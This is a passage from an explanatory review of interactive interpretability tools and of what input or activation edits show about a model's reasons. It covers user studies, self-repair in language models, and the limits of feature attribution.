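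In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result. They gave each of 90 beginners an interactive website, a blog post or a video series, followed by a seven-question quiz. Website users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group. Video viewers felt they understood about as much as website users did, but scored about as low as blog readers.

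The website's advantage over the blog was clearest on a question about how settings such as temperature affect the choice of the next word. Its users can change the temperature with a slider and watch the probabilities move, so they may well have learned something from moving the slider. But the website also has animations and a guided tour, and the study can't separate their effects from the slider's. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the 128 participants for failing checks of attention and engagement. Each group answered questions about the material it had studied, so the checks may not have been equally strict.

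Lincroft and colleagues, whose trial showed no advantage for PatchLens over Transformer Explainer on a knowledge quiz, also compared participants' quiz scores with their ratings of their own understanding. PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher (3.45 out of 5 against 3.30) but scored slightly lower, though neither difference was statistically clear. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. Self-ratings may therefore help a teacher find out who is struggling but be a poor way to choose between two tools.

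### Why the results are mixed

One possible explanation is that people test only what they already suspect. In interviews before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues found that some participants hardly used the what-if controls unless prompted. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a demonstration video and a reminder to use the controls, but decisions still didn't improve. The evidence from PatchLens is more encouraging. Its users wrote far more of their own prompts after seeing examples of useful questions, though nobody has shown that the extra prompts taught them more about the model.

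The tasks may also be too short. In Liu and colleagues' study, people with the interactive version took about 12 minutes for the training examples, all 20 decisions and the survey. Cho and colleagues allowed up to 45 minutes just for studying and found a benefit, but their study differed in so many other ways that the benefit can't be attributed to the extra time. The 2024 experiment with practitioners also suggests that a longer session wouldn't be enough, because people with static charts chose to stop early.

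The most likely problem with the newest studies seems to be that their tests didn't match their tools. The PatchLens quiz had no questions about moving internal states. Zhao and colleagues let people edit sentences but then asked them about the risks of AI in realistic scenarios. In their SemanticLens interviews, Labarta and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict how the model would respond to a new change.

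The studies from 2024 to 2026 give good reason to expect that interactive tools lead people to experiment more and sometimes make them more confident, but not yet that they help people understand a particular model better. A fairer trial would let one group choose its own changes and show a second group a recording of the same changes and results. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to changes that neither had seen. If the first group did better, the benefit would have to come from choosing the experiments, because both groups would have had the same information.

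## What a changed output shows about why the model answered

The tools in the earlier sections all encourage users to infer that if changing part of the input or an internal state changes the output, the changed part was a reason for the original answer. For example, when a grey square over a dog's face lowers the probability of "dog", the user infers that the face was a reason for the label. When a state copied from the Eiffel Tower prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the user infers that the state it replaced was a reason for "Rome".

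### The case for the inference

James Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law explains the field's strength partly because it also gives the strength for a different charge, or for a wire bent into a loop. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field. By this standard, the loan neuron's formula explains a refusal very well. It gives the decision for any income and debt and leaves out the applicant's name, which makes no difference to the decision.

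Some changes are poor tests because they affect the outcome in more than one way. Patients given a useless drug may recover through the placebo effect, so their recovery is not evidence that the drug works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the thing it is meant to change. Experiments inside a network can come close to meeting this requirement, because a program can overwrite one activation and leave the input and the weights alone. Changes to an input often alter more than intended. A grey square that hides a dog's face also makes the picture unlike the training data, and an image generator that adds makeup may also widen the jaw.

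When a change affects only what it was meant to affect, a different output shows that the output depended on the thing that changed in this case, though people usually want to conclude more.

### The same responses from different calculations

A trial can show that a drug speeds recovery without showing how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who study mechanisms would say that such a result has too little detail to describe a mechanism.

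Two networks can respond identically to every change in their inputs and still compute their outputs differently. Suppose two networks each take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one input is 1 (the XOR rule). The first has a unit for "at least one input is 1" and a unit for "both inputs are 1", and it outputs 1 when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. The second has a unit for "only the first input is 1" and a unit for "only the second input is 1", and it outputs 1 when either is on. The networks agree on all four possible inputs, so no change to the input can tell them apart. But switching off the "both" unit would make the first network output 1 when both inputs are 1, and the second network has no such unit.

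Experiments on internal values narrow the possible explanations but can still leave many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR alone. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. They also tested two proposed algorithms by swapping internal values between runs, much as PatchLens does. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

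In a larger set of small networks, none had only one valid reading. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of valid readings, at least up to four rules. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

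Networks trained separately on the same task can also learn different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some used an algorithm called Clock and others one called Pizza, depending partly on the network's width. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that one network can contain both.

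*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation, so the number of circuits probably overstates the problem. The ambiguity also matters more for some purposes than others. Any correct account of the model's responses will do for a loan applicant who needs to know which changes would lead to approval, but an engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know which internal parts to change.

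### When removing a cause changes nothing

Suppose a network recognises ambulances by their flashing lights or their lettering. One neuron outputs 5 when it detects the lights, another outputs 5 when it detects the lettering, and each outputs 0 otherwise. A later neuron takes the larger of the two outputs and subtracts 3 to get z, and the logistic function turns z into a probability.

| Light | Lettering | Larger signal | z | Probability of "ambulance" |
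|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| hidden | visible | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| visible | hidden | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |

Suppose a network relies only on two cues in an image, and its answer changes when both are hidden but not when just one is. An occlusion map made with a patch too small to cover both cues at once would be blank, even though the network uses both.

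*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this situation to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be strange to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller also discusses backup causes, which matter only when the main cause is missing. If the lettering neuron outputs 4 instead of 5, hiding the light alone lowers the probability to 0.73, while hiding the lettering alone still does nothing. Once the light is hidden, hiding the lettering too lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.05.

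Adding a cue can reveal an effect that removing it misses, so Mueller recommends testing in both directions. For example, painting the lettering on a plain van would raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.73. Perfect redundancy may be uncommon because causes in a network often add up, in which case removing any one of them has some effect. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration of two fully redundant, simultaneous causes in a large language model, although researchers had found backups.

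A cause can also seem to have no effect because its effects cancel out. Suppose extra income raises a loan score through one path and lowers it by the same amount through a unit that detects wealthy applicants. Changing the income doesn't change the score unless the user holds that unit fixed.

Occlusion can hide only what is in the picture, so it also misses evidence that comes from something being absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that use such evidence. A network might label a dog "Irish setter" partly because the picture contains no spaniel's snout. A counterfactual image that replaces the setter's snout with a spaniel's doesn't show whether that absence mattered, because the edit both removes evidence for the setter and adds evidence against it.

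### Language models that compensate for removed parts

Backups do occur in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

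Three attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information between words, help GPT-2 Small complete the well-studied sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads make up for much of the loss. Removing these along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

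Gong and colleagues search for backups by removing each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after the main heads are gone. They then rank the heads by

growth = effect after the main heads are gone − effect in the intact model

In the ambulance network with the weaker lettering signal, the lettering's growth in probability would be 0.68 − 0. In GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a random known backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. This suggests that the method finds backups for particular heads, not just heads that matter more in any damaged model.

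Researchers disagree about whether these backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the apparent compensation comes from parts that were already pushing against the answer. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two "core" neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal on a scale where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, but a permanent counterweight should follow a straight line:

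contribution to the right verdict = constant + slope × signal

For example, take a neuron with a constant of −1 and a slope of −2. It normally contributes −3. When the core's signal falls to 0, the neuron contributes −1, so the verdict recovers 2 points even though nothing has switched on.

Of the 81 downstream parts tested, 68 had a clear slope: 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 moved in the same direction as the core. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal levels predicted the responses at two levels in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 Small, on the sentence about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that could be tested were also counterweights.

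This is good evidence for permanent counterweights on this task, but Ahmad and colleagues studied a single true-or-false verdict, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit the pattern. Compensation also does not always appear. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified in each of four models and searched again, but found no strong, compact backup. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly across many parts.

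Whichever account is right, a small effect from removing a part can understate what the part does. Ahmad and colleagues add that "switching off" a neuron is often not a neutral test. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the false version. The neutral value is 5, so setting the activation to 0 pushes it far past the value for "false". Mueller notes that zero is a more natural "off" value for the components of a sparse autoencoder, because they are zero by default.

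### A change that works in one case

The ambulance network also shows why a successful change can be misleading. Adding a light to a plain van is sufficient to produce the label "ambulance". It isn't necessary, because the lettering would do the same, and it makes no difference to a van that already has the lettering (with both signals at 5). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines the effect of a change relative to the circumstances:

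effect = output with the change − output without it, in the same circumstances

A rule can also hold only over a limited range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spring, whose pull increases steadily as it stretches, until it breaks. The census network's response to capital gains was similar, so a user who tried only small gains would have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones.

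If one change affects a unit, and changing that unit affects the output, a user can't always conclude that the first change affects the output. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophers, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. In a network, covering a dog's ear might lower a unit's activation from 9 to 7, and setting that unit to 0 might flip the label. If the label flips only when the activation falls below 4, covering the ear won't flip it.

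### Remembering the edit that worked

Interactive tools make it easy to try dozens of changes and remember only the one that changed the answer. Suppose each of 40 minor word swaps flips a classifier's answer on 3% of prompts, because those prompts are close to the threshold. If the swaps act independently, a user who tries all 40 on one prompt has a 70% chance of finding at least one flip. That flip may be repeatable on that prompt, but the same swap would leave the answer unchanged on 97% of prompts. A chatbot's answers also vary randomly, which makes striking results even easier to find. Search algorithms such as DECE's select results in a similar way, since they keep going until something flips and then show a few of the many possible counterfactuals.

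The remedy is to compare the striking result with the effects of other changes. In the medical test by Basu and colleagues, suppressing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 missed cases, but suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 of the 47 previously correct answers wrong.

### Why attribution scores may not help

Rather than trying edits one by one, a user could rely on attribution scores to predict what a change would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular scores can be no better than guessing for this purpose. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

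- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as the training data or a black picture.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

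A one-feature model is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 40.

| Income | Approval probability, model A | Approval probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

By completeness, the score for income is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 in both models. But a small raise helps the applicant in model A and hurts them in model B, so the applicant can't tell from the score which effect to expect.

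Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. Then, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both. A developer could therefore deliberately build a model for which such explanations are misleading.

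It follows that any rule for reading the scores must satisfy

guaranteed rate of correct "no effect" answers ≤ 1 − guaranteed rate of correct "effect" answers

If a rule is guaranteed to detect 90% of real effects, it can be guaranteed to recognise at most 10% of the cases with no effect. Ignoring the scores and answering "effect" at random 90% of the time would do as well.

These are worst-case guarantees over all the models the user considers possible, so some SHAP scores can still be useful. For a linear model, they show how the output will change. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested several methods in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and checking whether each method's scores predicted the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient,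 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorems assume features that can take many values, so they don't directly cover LLM Analyzer's SHAP scores, where each phrase is either present or absent.

The proposed remedy is to run the model on the changes in question. If its output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when one feature moves by up to 0.05, the guaranteed chance of detection with n random tests is

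1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five tests are enough for a 92% guarantee. The number of tests rises steeply when features can act together, and a guarantee of just over 90% for ten features takes about 20,000 runs. Direct testing is therefore practical for a specific question about a few features, which a slider or an editing panel handles well.

### Stronger experiments

Changing several parts at once can reveal backups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to genetics, where a researcher who suspects a backup gene can switch off the main gene and then vary the other. Testing every combination is rarely possible, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps the most effective change and then looks for the next. This would find the ambulance network's weaker backup but would miss two equal cues, because removing either one alone has no effect. Testing every pair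 would find them, and there are only 190 pairs among 20 parts.

Systematic sweeps help with both selection and context. A program can apply the same change to hundreds of varied inputs, in both directions and at several strengths, and report both failures and successes. Mueller also recommends checking the result on separate inputs that differ from the first set in known ways.

A surprising result is stronger evidence when the hypothesis was fixed in advance. Ahmad and colleagues used only the model's weights to choose which parts to test, before changing any activations, and fitted their lines before running the intermediate levels. A user can do something similar by writing down a prediction before moving a slider, then testing it on inputs other than those that suggested it.

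Researchers can check an explanation by testing it on a model whose rule they already know. Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand to distinguish rightward motion from motion in both directions. One of its outputs subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion. Two standard methods, a heat map and a display of the most activating images, showed only the rightward motion. Hesse and colleagues knew this explanation was incomplete because they had set the weights. They recovered the leftward part by also computing heat maps for the other kind of input and looking for images that lowered the output the most. The planted flaws in the image tests of SCE and DiDAE serve the same purpose in trained networks, although a method that finds a planted rule may still miss one that nobody planted.

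### The seven cases compared

| Tools | What changes | Who chooses the change | What follows if the output changes | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion maps and Perturber | Part of a photograph, or a property of a scene | A program moves the patch; the user moves the sliders | The output depends on that alteration of this picture | The network learned to rely on whatever the patch hid |
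| What-If Tool | Values in one record | The user, sometimes guided by the nearest record with the other prediction | The edited values affect the prediction for this record | The same edit would affect other records, or the values left alone don't matter |
| DECE | Several values in one record | A search, within the user's limits | These changes together are enough to flip the prediction | They are the only way to flip it, or would work as advice |
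| LeapFactual, SCE and DiDAE | A picture, redrawn by a generator | An algorithm, sometimes with directions the user can lock or select | The classifier gives the new picture a different label | Any one visible difference caused the flip |
| LIT and LLM Analyzer | Words or phrases | The user, with suggestions from a program | If the difference persists over repeated runs, the answer depends on the wording | The edited phrase matters in other prompts |
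| GAN Dissection and SemanticLens | Internal units or components | The user, often from a ranked list | Changing this component can change the output | The network normally produces the output this way |
| PatchLens | One internal state, copied from another run | The user | The copied state is enough to change the answer to this prompt | The words shown in the cell caused the change, or no other state could have done it |
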